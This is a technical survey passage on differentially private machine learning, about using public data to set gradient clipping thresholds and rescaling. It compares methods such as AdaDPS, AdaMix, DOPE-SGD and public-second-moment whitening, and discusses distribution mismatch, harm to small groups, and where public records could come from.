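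At each step, AdaDPS computes the average gradient ĝ on a public batch and updates a running average of its squared entries. The square root of this running average, plus a small constant, gives a typical size A_j for each parameter j. AdaDPS divides entry j of every private gradient by A_j, clips the rescaled gradients at C and adds noise with standard deviation σC. It then updates the model without undoing the rescaling, so parameters with small gradients still get updates of a reasonable size. RMSProp, a common optimiser for training without privacy, rescales in the same way.

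In the earlier dp-GAN example, four parameters had gradients of typical size 3, 4, 0.3 and 0.4. Dividing by these sizes turns the gradient into (1, 1, 1, 1), which has length 2, so C = 2 is enough. With σ = 1, the noise in each rescaled entry is 2. In the original units it is 6, 8, 0.6 and 0.8, compared with about 5 for every parameter under a single threshold without rescaling. The squared noise adds up to 101 either way, but rescaling moves more of it to the parameters with larger gradients, which can better tolerate it. AdaDPS also avoids the error in dp-GAN's privacy proof, because it clips each gradient as a whole and its sensitivity is therefore C.

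Rescaling works better before clipping and adding noise than after. The third parameter has a rescaled signal of 1 either way, but its noise is 2 if the trainer rescales first and 5/0.3, or about 17, if the trainer rescales last. Li and colleagues compared AdaDPS with a baseline that applied the same public estimates after adding the noise, and AdaDPS clearly did better.

Their theory also favours rescaling when most gradient entries are small. For convex losses, the error from privacy is proportional to

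√(A₁ + A₂ + … + A_d) / (nε),

where n is the number of private records. The corresponding figure for DP-SGD has √d in the numerator. However, this comparison treats C as a constant, although dividing by small A_j makes the gradients longer. If every rescaled entry has a typical size of 1, C has to be about √d. The proof also assumes that nothing is clipped and that, for every parameter and step, the squared public and private average gradients differ by at most a fixed factor.

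Using the average public gradient is less risky here than in PPSGD, because only differences in cancellation between parameters distort the rescaling. If cancellation shrinks all the A_j by the same factor, the trainer can compensate by changing C and the learning rate.

Li and colleagues tested AdaDPS on text, where the gradients for rare words are usually zero but often informative. The table shows the accuracy of linear models that classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative (ε = 2.8) and predict the tags of Stack Overflow posts (ε = 0.84). Public data amounted to 1% of the training data. The table also includes mirror descent, an earlier method that takes a weighted average of the noisy private gradient and a public one.

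| Method | IMDB | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Mirror descent with public data | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| AdaDPS, in-distribution public data | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| AdaDPS, related public data | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| AdaDPS, word frequencies only | 0.75 | 0.41 |

The related data were Amazon product reviews for IMDB and posts from four of 400 users for Stack Overflow. These data worked almost as well as in-distribution data, probably because AdaDPS needs only the relative sizes of the gradient entries, not their directions. General knowledge of how often words occur was nearly as useful and requires no public records.

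AdaDPS helps less when adaptive optimisers already work well despite the noise. On a network that compresses and reconstructs MNIST digits, it reduced the error by 29% compared with DP-SGD but by only 4% compared with a private version of Adam.

Nasr and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2. DOPE-SGD reached 75.1% accuracy, while AdaDPS and mirror descent both reached 68.7%, or 69.1% and 70.5% respectively with generated images. These figures probably understate how well AdaDPS and mirror descent can perform, since plain DP-SGD with a warm start on generated images reached 72.0% in the ablation.

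A more drastic option is to clip changes in loss instead of gradients. Zeroth-order methods measure only how much each record's loss changes when the model's parameters move a short way in a chosen direction, so the trainer clips one number per record. *Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Public Data* (2025) uses gradients from public data to guide these measurements. Its best variant matched or beat the best gradient-based methods that use public data, and it trained much faster.

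### Whitening data that have no upper limit

AdaDPS rescales each parameter separately, so it ignores correlations between them. For linear regression, *Enhancing Differentially Private Linear Regression via Public Second-Moment* (Cao and Zhang, 2025) corrects for both scale and correlation, and it transforms the records instead of their gradients. The method needs the public second-moment matrix, the average of xxᵀ over the public feature vectors x.

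1. Compute the public second-moment matrix S.
2. Multiply every private feature vector by S^(−1/2). This is called whitening, and it makes the features roughly uncorrelated and equal in size. Divide every private response by the typical size of the public responses.
3. Clip each whitened vector to length √(d(1 + log(2n/η))) and each response to √(1 + log(2n/η)), where d is the number of features, n is the number of private records and η is a small failure probability.
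4. Compute the two summaries that linear regression needs, which are the second-moment matrix of the whitened features and the average product of features and response. Add Gaussian noise to both.
5. Solve the regression from the noisy summaries and convert the coefficients back to the original units.

The clipping threshold in step 3 does not depend on the private or public values. For d = 10, n = 10,000 and η = 0.05, it is 11.8, while a whitened vector typically has length √10, about 3.2. Few records are therefore clipped, even though the original features may have no upper limit.

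Whitening also makes the matrix inversion in step 5 less sensitive to noise. If the private matrix has an eigenvalue of 0.05, noise of 0.04 can move it anywhere between 0.01 and 0.09, so its inverse can range from 11 to 100. With an eigenvalue of 1, the same noise changes the inverse by only about 4%.

Cao, Bi and Zhang (2026), in *Differentially Private Truncation of Unbounded Data via Public Second Moments*, extend the method to other regression models. They assume that public and private features come from the same distribution, with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Their first theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − 2η, all eigenvalues of the whitened second-moment matrix lie between

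(1 + e)⁻² and (1 − e)⁻²,

where e is proportional to √(d/n_pub) + √(log(1/η)/n_pub) and n_pub is the number of public records. The number of public records therefore has to exceed the number of features by some margin, but it need not grow with the private dataset. In Cao and Zhang's simulations with ten features, going from 11 to 20 public records reduced the error substantially, and further records helped less and less.

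A second theorem limits the error of the noisy inverse. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the true second-moment matrix and κ̄ the average ratio of its eigenvalues to λ. For large samples and little regularisation, and leaving out a shared factor, the limits are

- with private data only: (κ̄ + log(n/η)/λ) / λ
- with whitening: log(n/η) / λ.

If λ = 0.01, whitening lowers the limit by a factor of at least 100. Part of this reduction arises because the private-only clipping threshold in the comparison stays large even when the features are small. Standardising the features would remove that part.

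Cao and Zhang compared the two approaches using 50 public records. The table gives the average distance between the private coefficients and the true ones. For real data, the distance is measured from the coefficients of an ordinary regression on the full dataset. The privacy budget is ρ = 1 in a variant of DP, which implies ε ≤ 7.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Data | Features | Private records | Private data only | With whitening |
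|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 10 | 30,000 | 0.669 | 0.138 |
| Simulated | 10 | 500,000 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| Power plant output | 4 | 9,518 | 0.127 | 0.030 |
| White wine ratings | 11 | 4,839 | 3.43 | 0.276 |

The private-only method had an unfair advantage because it takes its threshold from the private records without adding noise. Whitening still performed much better, most clearly on the wine data, where the features are strongly correlated. When the simulated features were uncorrelated and equal in size, the two methods performed similarly.

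The comparison omits a regression on the public records alone. In the simulation, the responses contain so little noise that the standard formula for least squares gives an error of only about 0.04 to 0.08 from 50 public records. This error is lower than that of whitening with 30,000 private records, but not with 500,000. Wine ratings are much harder to predict, so 50 records would probably not be enough for them. Whitening also remains useful when the public data have no responses. Cao and colleagues point out that it needs only the second-moment matrix, which an organisation may be able to publish without releasing individual records.

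They also applied whitening to logistic regression with Newton's method, which inverts a noisy matrix at every step. On a bank's marketing data, with 10% of the records public, the private-only version failed to converge without regularisation (a penalty on large coefficients), while the whitened version converged.

Cao and Zhang also tested whitening against a version of DOPE-SGD that uses all private records at every step. On simulated data with ten features, 50 public records and 5,000 to 25,000 private ones, the DOPE-style method was more accurate, while whitening was much faster because it adds noise only once and needs no learning rate. Cao and Zhang give contradictory accounts of which method was more stable. The difference in accuracy is unsurprising because the DOPE-style method learns from the public responses at every step, and in this simulation those responses almost determine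 the answer, whereas whitening uses them only to set a scale.

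## What happens when public and private gradients differ

A clipping threshold chosen using public records suits private records only if the two sets have gradients of similar length. If the lengths differ, the model can be less accurate, but the privacy guarantee still holds because the noise scales with the threshold.

### A threshold that is wrong by a factor of two

In the earlier example, 800 gradients of length 0.5 pointed one way, 200 of length 5 pointed the other way, and the true average was −0.6. The best threshold for a single step was C = 4. Suppose a trainer would choose this threshold if the public gradients matched the private ones, but the public gradients are half or twice as long as the private ones.

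| Public gradients | C | Clipped average | Bias | Noise | Error of one step | Error averaged over 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as long | 2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Equally long | 4 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Twice as long | 8 | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The high threshold is the worst for a single step. The last column assumes the gradients stay the same for 25 steps, so averaging reduces the noise to a fifth and leaves the bias unchanged. Under this assumption, the low threshold is by far the worst, and the high threshold does better than C = 4. Real gradients change during training, but a bias that keeps its direction does more damage over a run than one would expect from its size in a single step.

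A high threshold still wastes privacy budget. Once C exceeds the norm of every private gradient, doubling it doubles the noise and changes nothing else. Halving σ would restore the original noise, but in the earlier AdaMix calculation with μ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it would raise ε from about 2 to 4.4.

The whitening method of Cao and colleagues, which clips records instead of gradients, can tolerate such an error. In the earlier example with ten features and 10,000 private records, its threshold was 11.8, while the longest whitened vector would have a length of about 6 if the features were Gaussian. If the private features were twice as large as the public ones, the longest would be about 12, and clipping would still affect almost no records. When the public and private data match, however, this high threshold adds more noise than a lower one would.

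### What a different learning rate can repair

A wrong threshold also changes the size of the model's steps, and the trainer can correct that part by changing the learning rate. The following is a derivation from the DP-SGD update, not an experimental finding. With learning rate η, the update is

−(η/B) · (Σ clip(gᵢ) + σCz),

where z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers.

- If C is shorter than every private gradient, the update is −(ηC/B) · (Σuᵢ + σz), where uᵢ is the gradient gᵢ scaled to length 1. Only the product ηC matters, so a higher learning rate makes up for a lower C, as noted earlier.
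- If C is longer than every private gradient, the update is −(η/B) · (Σgᵢ + σCz). Raising C increases the noise but not the signal, and η multiplies both, so no learning rate restores the original ratio. A smaller η averages the noise over more steps, but the privacy budget limits their number.
- If C lies between the shortest and the longest gradient, it determines how much the records count relative to one another. In the example, a long gradient counts eight times as much as a short one at C = 4 and four times as much at C = 2. The learning rate cannot change these ratios. At C = 2 the clipped average is zero, and it stays zero at any learning rate.

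### Public records that the model has already fitted

As described for AdaMix, a warm start can shrink public gradients more than private ones, causing a mismatch even when the public and private data come from the same distribution.

In binary logistic regression with features of length 1, for example, the length of a record's gradient is 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. After a warm start, this probability might be 0.99 for a public record and 0.7 for an unseen private one. Their gradients would then have lengths 0.01 and 0.3, a thirtyfold difference.

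Suppose the trainer would choose C = 0.3 using unseen records but chooses C = 0.01 using the fitted ones. The table shows what three private records contribute to the sum under each threshold, and the difference that remains after the trainer multiplies the learning rate by 30.

| Probability of correct class | Gradient length | Contribution at C = 0.3 | At C = 0.01 | At C = 0.01, learning rate × 30 |
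|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.3 |

The higher learning rate restores the contributions of the two harder records and returns the noise to its level at C = 0.3, but the easy record now counts six times as much as it should. If most private records are easy, they will dominate the update.

Raising the learning rate corrects a mismatch even less completely in AdaMix, because it also enlarges the update's public gradients and its penalty on large weights, neither of which depends on C_t. Golatkar and colleagues tried several learning rates for each ε, the largest at least five times the smallest, so tuning may have hidden part of any mismatch.

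The AdaMix experiments do not compare public and private gradient lengths, so the size of the mismatch is unknown. The warm start lasted 200 passes over the public images, which may or may not have been enough to fit them closely. In discussing projection, Golatkar and colleagues remark that public and private gradients "behave differently" once the public data are also used for training. The directions of the public gradients still remained useful throughout private training, since projecting the private gradients onto them generally lost less than half as much as projecting onto random directions.

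The gap could be extreme with deeper networks. Many of the public images that Nasr and colleagues used had zero loss after the warm start, and so zero gradient. If more than 90% of the public records had zero gradient, AdaMix's rule would set C to zero and the private records would contribute nothing.

Cross-validation might avoid the need to keep some public records out of the warm start. With five public images per class, the trainer would fit five temporary classifiers, each leaving out a different image from every class, and measure the gradients on the omitted images. The warm start could then use all the images. This is only a suggestion, and the estimate would become outdated as private training changed the model.

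### Public data from another source

Golatkar and colleagues tested AdaMix under a distribution shift with DomainNet, a collection that shows the same kinds of object in different styles. The main text of their paper describes public photographs and private paintings, but the caption of the results plot describes the reverse. The caption is more likely to be right, because it explains the individual curves and repeatedly identifies the test images as photographs. The discrepancy matters little for the conclusion, since in both versions the private and test images share one style and the public images have the other.

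AdaMix did significantly better than a classifier trained only on the public images, whose style differed from the private ones, and at large ε it did nearly as well as training without privacy. The results are given only as curves, not as numbers. A curve for fully private training would show whether mismatched public images were better than none, but the caption doesn't list one.

The test does not isolate the threshold's effect either, because the shift also affects AdaMix's warm start, projection and public gradients. The threshold was probably too low, since the classifier had fitted one style and would have made larger errors on the other.

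Nasr and colleagues tested DOPE-SGD, which clips private gradients around the average public gradient ĝ, with several kinds of out-of-distribution data. They found that using such data without precautions can reduce accuracy, because ĝ may be far from the private gradients. To limit this, they cap the length of ĝ at λ before clipping around it.

Suppose ĝ = (4, 3) and a private gradient is (−0.8, −0.6), which points the opposite way. Clipping the difference at C = 1 and adding ĝ back gives (3.2, 2.4), so the record pushes the model in the wrong direction. With λ = 0.5, ĝ shrinks to (0.4, 0.3) and the result is (−0.4, −0.3), which points the same way as the private gradient but is half as long.

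The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with DOPE-SGD and three sources of public images. CIFAR-100 contains similar photographs of other kinds of objects, and PathMNIST contains biomedical images. The second column gives the accuracy of DP-SGD without public data.

| ε | No public data | 2,000 CIFAR-10 images | CIFAR-100 | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.8% | 72.1% | 76.3% | 57.9% |
| 2 | 64.9% | 75.1% | 77.3% | 68.9% |
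| 4 | 71.9% | 77.9% | 81.5% | 75.6% |
| 6 | 77.0% | 80.0% | 84.9% | 79.3% |

CIFAR-100 worked better than the in-distribution images, presumably because it has 50,000 training images instead of 2,000. Most of its benefit came from the warm start. At ε = 2, a warm start on CIFAR-100 followed by ordinary DP-SGD reached 75.9% accuracy, which was more than the complete method achieved with 2,000 in-distribution images. Adding a tenth of CIFAR-100 to the training batches raised accuracy to 76.4%, and clipping around the public gradient raised it to 77.1%. Adding all of CIFAR-100 to the batches lowered accuracy.

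Clipping around the public gradient gained 0.7 points with CIFAR-100, compared with 1.1 points in the in-distribution experiment. The distribution shift may explain the smaller gain, but the two experiments also differ in the number of public images and in how good the model already was. With PathMNIST, Nasr and colleagues report that their techniques improved on their baselines by only 0.8 to 1.8 points.

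The results for text are similar. Nasr and colleagues trained a small language model on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. Their public data was a related collection called WikiText-3, and they removed the text that appeared in both. At ε = 2, DOPE-SGD reached a perplexity of 68, compared with 78 for DP-SGD with a warm start on the same public text. When the public data was 4% of WikiText-2 itself, the figures were 184 and 206. The in-distribution sample was again much less useful than the related data, probably because it was far smaller. At ε = 1, however, DOPE-SGD's advantage with the related text was only two points, 77 compared with 79.

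These results look more encouraging than the assessment by Cummings and colleagues, who write that adaptive methods using public data "suffer significantly" under a distribution shift. Their examples include AdaMix and DOPE-SGD, but they cite no measurements. Their claim is compatible with these results if the shift mainly reduces the benefit of public gradients after the warm start. They consider it an open question whether adaptive DP-SGD can benefit from out-of-distribution data.

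Unsuitable public data can also do serious harm. In *Choosing Public Datasets for Private Machine Learning via Gradient Subspace Distance*, Gu, Kamath and Wu (2023) trained a classifier on private chest X-rays. The training method splits each private gradient into a part along the main directions of the public gradients and a remainder, then clips the two separately. They measured the classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 50% for guessing.

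| Public data | AUC | Gradient subspace distance |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays from the same collection | 69.02% | 0.15 |
| X-rays from another collection | 66.62% | 0.36 |
| None | 64.90% | |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.80% | 0.55 |

Using CIFAR-100 as public data helped a lot with CIFAR-10 but made the X-ray classifier no better than guessing. The harm came from wrong gradient directions rather than a wrong clipping threshold.

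None of these experiments measures the harm from a shifted threshold alone. Nasr and colleagues chose C for DOPE-SGD by a search, not from public gradients. A direct test would keep AdaMix's warm start and public updates fixed and vary only the public dataset used to compute C_t. Without such a test, the harm from a shifted threshold can only be estimated by calculation.

### Unequal harm to groups

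A threshold can suit most private records but be far too low for a small group. Suppose 2% of the private records have gradients of length 5 and the rest have gradients of length 0.5. A random public sample of 50 records has a 36% chance of including none of the small group. With 335 records, the chance is 0.1%.

A larger sample does not solve the problem if the trainer sets C at the 90th percentile, because all of the group's gradient norms lie above it. Even with a perfect sample, C is about 0.5. Clipping then cuts the group's gradients to a tenth of their length and leaves all others unchanged, so the group's share of the total gradient length falls from 17% to 2%.

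Golatkar and colleagues suggest collecting public data that cover every subpopulation well. If the group made up 20% of the public sample, the 90th percentile would be 5 and the group's gradients would keep their full length, but the noise would be ten times as large for everyone.

A threshold that adapts during training can make the inequality worse. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an example of estimating a mean, in which 60% of the data points are close to 0 and 40% are close to 1, so the mean is 0.4. Each point's gradient is its distance from the current estimate, and the rule adjusts the threshold C until half of the gradients are longer than C.

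As the estimate nears 0, the gradients of the majority of points, which are near 0, become short. Only the 40% of points near 1 have gradients longer than C. Because this is less than half, the rule lowers C. When C is very small, clipping gives every point's gradient the same length, so the larger group determines the estimate, which ends at 0 instead of 0.4.

Zhao and colleagues prevent this by setting a lower limit on C, which must be high enough. In this example, the estimate settles where the two groups' clipped gradients cancel. With C = 0.6 this happens at the true mean of 0.4, but with C = 0.3 it happens at 0.2, where the majority contributes 0.6 × 0.2 and the minority 0.4 × 0.3, both equal to 0.12.

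Tests of the lower limit used five datasets and no public data. Two were Fashion MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, and a version of MNIST with about 600 images of the digit 8 and 6,000 of most other digits. On these two, the limit raised accuracy on the worst class by more than 10 percentage points over adaptive clipping without a limit, and by 5 points over a constant threshold.

The adaptive rule in these experiments aimed to set C at 40% of the median gradient length. AdaMix uses the 90th percentile, which is much higher, so its threshold should collapse less easily. It could still collapse if the hard group were smaller than 10% or if the model had fitted nearly all the public records.

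A lower limit on C would help in both cases, and it uses no privacy budget if the trainer chooses it in advance. Zhao and colleagues found that a lower limit of 0.1 worked almost as well as a tuned one in all their settings. In the earlier logistic regression example, it would raise C from 0.01 to 0.1. The right value depends on the scale of the gradients, so 0.1 may not suit other models.

Evidence from medical data is less clear. *SoftAdaClip* (Soleymani, Dadsetan and Rudzicz, 2025) compared groups by gender, age and ethnicity in two hospital datasets and one income dataset. Groups whose gradients were shortened most by clipping tended to have higher losses. This does not prove that clipping caused the higher losses, because records that a model predicts badly usually have longer gradients anyway. Adaptive clipping with a private quantile did not significantly reduce the differences between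 groups compared with a fixed threshold.

Their own method multiplies each gradient g by tanh(C/‖g‖) instead of cutting off its length at C. It reduced the differences between groups by up to 48% compared with ordinary adaptive clipping, but the smooth function did not consistently help when the threshold was fixed. Gradients of length C, 2C and 10C become 0.76C, 0.92C and nearly C, so the method does little to distinguish very long gradients.

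Better public data may not entirely remove differences between groups. Cummings and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for some distributions, a private model cannot both treat groups equally and be usefully accurate.

### Detecting a mismatch

Gu and colleagues developed the gradient subspace distance to choose between public datasets before training. They compute per-example gradients on one private and one public batch, with random labels and the same model. A singular value decomposition then finds the k main directions of each set of gradients. If θ₁, …, θₖ are the angles between the two sets of directions, the distance is

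√(k − cos²θ₁ − … − cos²θₖ).

The distance between public and private gradients is zero if their directions span the same space. In the X-ray experiment, a smaller distance meant a more accurate classifier. The ranking of public datasets by distance stayed nearly the same throughout training in the tests, so one measurement at the start was enough to choose between them.

The distance cannot show whether the clipping threshold C is right, because it depends only on the gradients' directions. It would not change if every public gradient were 30 times shorter. Measuring it before the warm start would also miss any mismatch the warm start creates.

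The basic version is not private, because it uses private gradients without adding noise. Gu and colleagues expect it to leak as little as ordinary tuning does, but a strict guarantee requires their private version, which adds protection when it computes the private directions.

Counting how many private gradients exceed C is a more direct test of the threshold. One record changes the count by at most 1, so a little Gaussian noise is enough to protect that record. For AdaMix with σ = 20, releasing one count with noise of standard deviation 20 uses as much privacy budget as one of the roughly 28 training steps at ε = 1. With 5,000 private images, this noise changes the measured share by about 0.4 percentage points. If the trainer expects 10% of the gradients to exceed C and finds 60%, the public gradients are clearly too short to set C.

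Repeating the count at every step can be even cheaper. Zhao and colleagues add ten times as much noise to the count as to the normalised gradients. The combined noise multiplier is

1/√(1/σ² + 1/(10σ)²) = 0.995σ,

so the trainer can keep the same guarantee by increasing all the noise by about 0.5%. With batches of 1,000 and σ = 1, the share is accurate to about one percentage point, apart from the sampling error of the batch.

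A count shows that C is wrong but not what it should be. Wei and colleagues use a private histogram of gradient lengths, which shows the whole distribution. Each record falls into one bin, so adding or removing a record changes the histogram by only 1, and all the bins together use no more privacy budget than a single count. If the private 90th percentile is 30 times the public one, the trainer can multiply the public threshold by 30 and check again later.

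Neither test reveals harm to a small group, because a group that makes up 2% of the records hardly affects the overall share of records that are clipped. If every record belongs to only one group, the trainer could count clipped records separately for each group without weakening the privacy guarantee. But in a group of 100 records, noise with a standard deviation of 20 amounts to 20 percentage points. With that much noise, the trainer could notice that clipping affects everyone in the group, but could not tell a share of 10% from one of 30%.

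## Whether suitable public data exist

A private count of clipped gradients can show that the threshold is wrong, but the trainer needs some public records to start. Most of the experiments described so far don't show how easy such records are to find, because the researchers made the public sets themselves.

### Public sets made by splitting a dataset

In the tests of dp-GAN and PPSGD, and in the main tests of AdaMix and DOPE-SGD, the public and private records came from the same collection, so they had the same distribution, fields and labels. This is a sensible way to measure what a method could gain from ideal public data, but it does not show whether a hospital or a bank could get such data.

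Wang and Zhou themselves argue that if a field had plenty of public data, nobody would value its private data so highly. They still expect a small number of public records to be available in many applications. Pichapati, Suresh and colleagues (2019) developed *AdaCliP*, which adapts the clipping to each parameter, with user data in mind, such as typing histories and medical and financial records. They mention an earlier proposal to bound gradient lengths with public data, but "assume no access to public data". The sentence that should explain why is unfinished, so it is unclear whether they thought such data too rare or too risky.

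Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (*Position*, 2022) criticise a similar habit in research on public pretraining, where a large model is trained first on web data without privacy and then on private data with DP. Researchers often pretrain on ImageNet and treat CIFAR-10 as private, although ImageNet contains all ten of CIFAR-10's classes. CLIP classifies 96.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without having trained on that dataset, so private training can improve accuracy only a little. In two other studies, researchers treated a proprietary Google collection as public and ImageNet, which any researcher can download, as private.

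This criticism applies even more strongly to the clipping experiments, since a random split makes the two distributions identical rather than similar. Tramèr and colleagues want benchmarks that use sensitive data released for research, such as hospital records. A test of clipping could use public records from one hospital and private records from another. Gu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with public X-rays from a second collection, but they tested the directions of public gradients, not a clipping threshold.

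### What exists in medicine and official statistics

*Do You Really Need Public Data?* argues that tables of health, financial and government data rarely have public equivalents. Each table has its own columns, the law often restricts access, and little of what a model learns from one table carries over to another.

Suitable public data can be scarce. Hod and Canetti (2024), in *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births*, describe helping Israel's Ministry of Health publish synthetic records based on 165,915 births from 2014. They had to choose among many ways of grouping the data and many settings for the generator, but the secure environment that held the registry had too little computing power to try them all. The only open birth records they knew of came from the United States, so they ran the search on a sample of American births from 2019, with about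 as many births as Israel had in 2014.

The American records contained all six fields that the ministry wanted to release. Hod and Canetti kept only the settings that had at least a 10% chance of passing the ministry's accuracy checks on the American data. One of these settings then passed the checks on the Israeli registry. The largest error in the published counts was below 0.5% of all records, against a limit of 1%. The American data also guided the choice of privacy budget. The trials showed that ε = 1 would give poor data, and the final budget was ε = 9.98.

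The project did not use DP-SGD, so it had no gradients to clip, but data from another country and year were good enough for choosing its settings. The United States had published individual birth records for decades, and few fields will have a similar source. The American agency had protected those records by removing identifiers and making some fields coarser. The Israeli ministry had also planned to use traditional anonymisation before it turned to DP. The American mothers therefore had only the kind of protection that the project set out to improve on, although choosing settings reveals very little about them.

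Earlier editions of a survey are another realistic source of public data. One test in *Do You Really Need Public Data?* used 1,469 records from a 2023 Spanish disability survey as the private data and records from the 2020 edition as the public data. At ε = 1, warm-starting a private classifier on the older survey raised its AUC by 0.19. This benefit came from training on the public records, but they could also be used to set a clipping threshold.

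The evidence for medical images is mixed. Tramèr and colleagues use the name "Transfermania" for a possible world where public data represent sensitive tasks well, and "Privacyland" for one where they do not. They cite a large model trained on web images that reached only 59.6% accuracy on a medical dataset, slightly better than guessing. They also cite later work in which models pretrained on public images and fine-tuned with DP came close to non-private accuracy on chest X-rays. That work did not include private training from scratch, so it is hard to tell how much the public images helped.

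### Web data and consent

Web data are the easiest to get, but Tramèr and colleagues object to treating them as public, because people post information for a particular purpose or do not know that it is online. One man put his phone number on documents he sent to a government body, and GPT-2 could later produce the number when given his name. GPT-2's training data also included a transcript of a private chat whose participants probably did not know it had been recorded. Fine-tuning such a model with DP does not protect the people in its pretraining data, even if a company calls the result privacy-preserving. Tramèr and colleagues make a moral argument and leave aside legal liability, which varies between countries.

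Cummings and colleagues, including Kamath, repeat the warning about data posted without consent or for one specific use. Deleting a problematic collection does not undo its earlier use. CIFAR-10, which many of the experiments above use as a benchmark, is a sample from a scraped collection of 80 million images. The creators of that larger collection withdrew it after researchers found offensive pictures in it.

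How much of this applies to a clipping threshold depends on what else the trainer does with the public records. Tramèr and colleagues describe harm from models that memorise their training data. AdaMix trains on the public images without noise, so the objection applies to it in full. A trainer who uses the records only to set C_t takes one number from them per step, so a phone number seems unlikely to end up in the model that way.

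Thresholds can still reveal something, as a short derivation shows. In logistic regression with two classes and features of length 1, a record with features x and label y (+1 or −1) has a gradient of length 1/(1 + exp(y·wᵀx)) at the model w. If this record sets the threshold at step t, then

ln(1/C_t − 1) = y · w_tᵀx.

Anyone who knows C_t and w_t therefore has a linear equation for the record. If the record has 20 features and sets the threshold at 20 training steps whose models differ enough, an attacker who knows which steps these are can solve for yx, which gives the features up to sign. The trainer can prevent this by releasing only the final model and keeping the thresholds secret. Rounding each C_t to increments of, say, 10% would also make the equations much less precise, with little loss of accuracy.

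Consent is also easier to obtain for so few records. Tramèr and colleagues point out that asking for consent becomes difficult when pretraining datasets are so large, up to terabytes of text. A trainer who needs 50 records can ask 50 people and read every record before using it. The trainer still has to ask, though, and explain the risk. A user who agrees to share data "to help improve this product" may expect the developer to see it, but not that other users could extract it from a model.

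The other privacy concern about public pretraining is that the best pretrained models are too large to run on a phone, so people have to send private data to a company's servers to use them. This concern hardly applies to setting a clipping threshold from public records, which does not make the model any larger. In federated learning, the public records can also stay on the server.

### How similar the records have to be

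Public data plausibly need to resemble the private data less closely for setting a clipping threshold than for training a model. AdaMix's warm start has to find about 137,000 weights that suit the private images, while a percentile rule uses only the lengths of the public gradients. The public and private gradients also come from the same model, so they share part of their scale. In AdaMix's classifier, a gradient's length depends mainly on how wrong the prediction is, so the two sets of images only need to be about equally difficult for the current model.

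Completely unrelated images would fail even this test and provide almost no useful information. Suppose all features have length 1 and a trainer gives the images random labels from the 67 classes of MIT-67. If the model spreads its predictions evenly over the classes, every gradient has length √(1 − 1/67), or about 0.99. If its predictions are confident, nearly all of them are wrong, and the lengths are close to the known maximum of 1.41.

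Poorly chosen public data could cause a much larger error in a deep network with no such upper limit, though a private count of clipped gradients could reveal it.

### Published cases and collected examples

Wang and Zhou suggest three sources of small public datasets. A doctor with private hospital records could use typical cases published by disease control centres. A lawyer with clients' files could use open court judgments, and a head teacher with confidential student questionnaires could use reports by teaching supervisors. Wang and Zhou's theory assumes that public and private records have the same distribution, but they did not test any of these sources.

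The supervisors' reports are the least promising, because the trainer needs records with the same fields as the private ones to compute a gradient, and a supervisor's report does not contain a student's answers to a questionnaire. Court judgments are closer to a lawyer's files, but they leave out disputes that the parties settled. The judgments may also contain personal details about people who had no say in their publication.

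Published medical cases may have the right fields, but they have been selected, which can bias a clipping threshold C set at the 90th percentile of gradient length. A collection of typical cases may leave out those with the longest gradients. If it contains only the 80% with the shortest gradients, its 90th percentile is the 72nd percentile of all cases. With exponentially distributed lengths, C would then be 45% too low, nearly as bad as the halved threshold that did so much damage in the earlier example. If the editors prefer unusual cases and choose only from the fifth with the longest gradients, the 90th percentile of their collection is the 98th percentile of all cases, and C is 70% too high under the same distribution.

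Golatkar and colleagues propose collecting or synthesising a few labelled examples of each class. This is easy for indoor scenes, since anyone can photograph their own kitchen, but harder for a rare disease, where every example must come from a patient who consents.

A public dataset with equal numbers of examples from each class can also distort the threshold. Suppose 5% of a hospital's patients have a disease, and their gradients have length 0.9 while all others have length 0.1. The 90th percentile of gradient length is 0.1 in the private data but 0.9 in a public set with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, so using the public threshold would make the noise nine times as large. A weighted percentile corrects this. If each sick person has weight 0.1 and each healthy person 1.9, the sick make up 5% of the total weight and the threshold returns to 0.1. The trainer can take the 5% from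 published health statistics, which uses no privacy budget. Some trainers may still prefer the higher threshold because it clips the sick patients' gradients less.

### Volunteers

The hospital could also ask its own patients to volunteer their records. A volunteered record can count as public data even if nobody publishes it. The record can stay in the hospital, and the hospital can promise to use it only to set the clipping threshold. These records come from the right population and have the right fields and labels.

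Suppose a hospital asks 150 patients for permission to use their records as public data, and about 50 agree. Those who agree may differ from those who refuse. For example, patients with a stigmatised illness might refuse more often.

| Patients | Share of all patients | Share who agree | Share of volunteers | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to predict | 80% | 40% | 94% | 0.2 |
| Hard to predict | 20% | 10% | 6% | 0.8 |

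The 90th percentile is 0.8 for all patients but 0.2 for the volunteers, so the threshold is four times too low. Asking more patients to volunteer would not help, because the hard cases would still make up only 6% of the volunteers.

Weighting can correct this too, if the hospital knows what distinguishes the two groups. Each hard patient has to count four times as much as an easy one, because hard patients were a quarter as likely to agree. With 3 hard patients among 50 volunteers, their weighted share is 12/59, or 20%, and the threshold rises to 0.8. But the result depends on three people, and a sample of 50 volunteers has a 5% chance of including no hard patients. If patients refuse for reasons that do not appear in their files, the hospital cannot calculate the weights.

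Using volunteers' data also complicates the hospital's privacy claims. Tramèr and colleagues worry that people already find DP hard to understand and that a second, unprotected tier of data makes it harder. A hospital that advertises a private model should therefore say that the guarantee does not cover the volunteers.

### Records with only labels or only features

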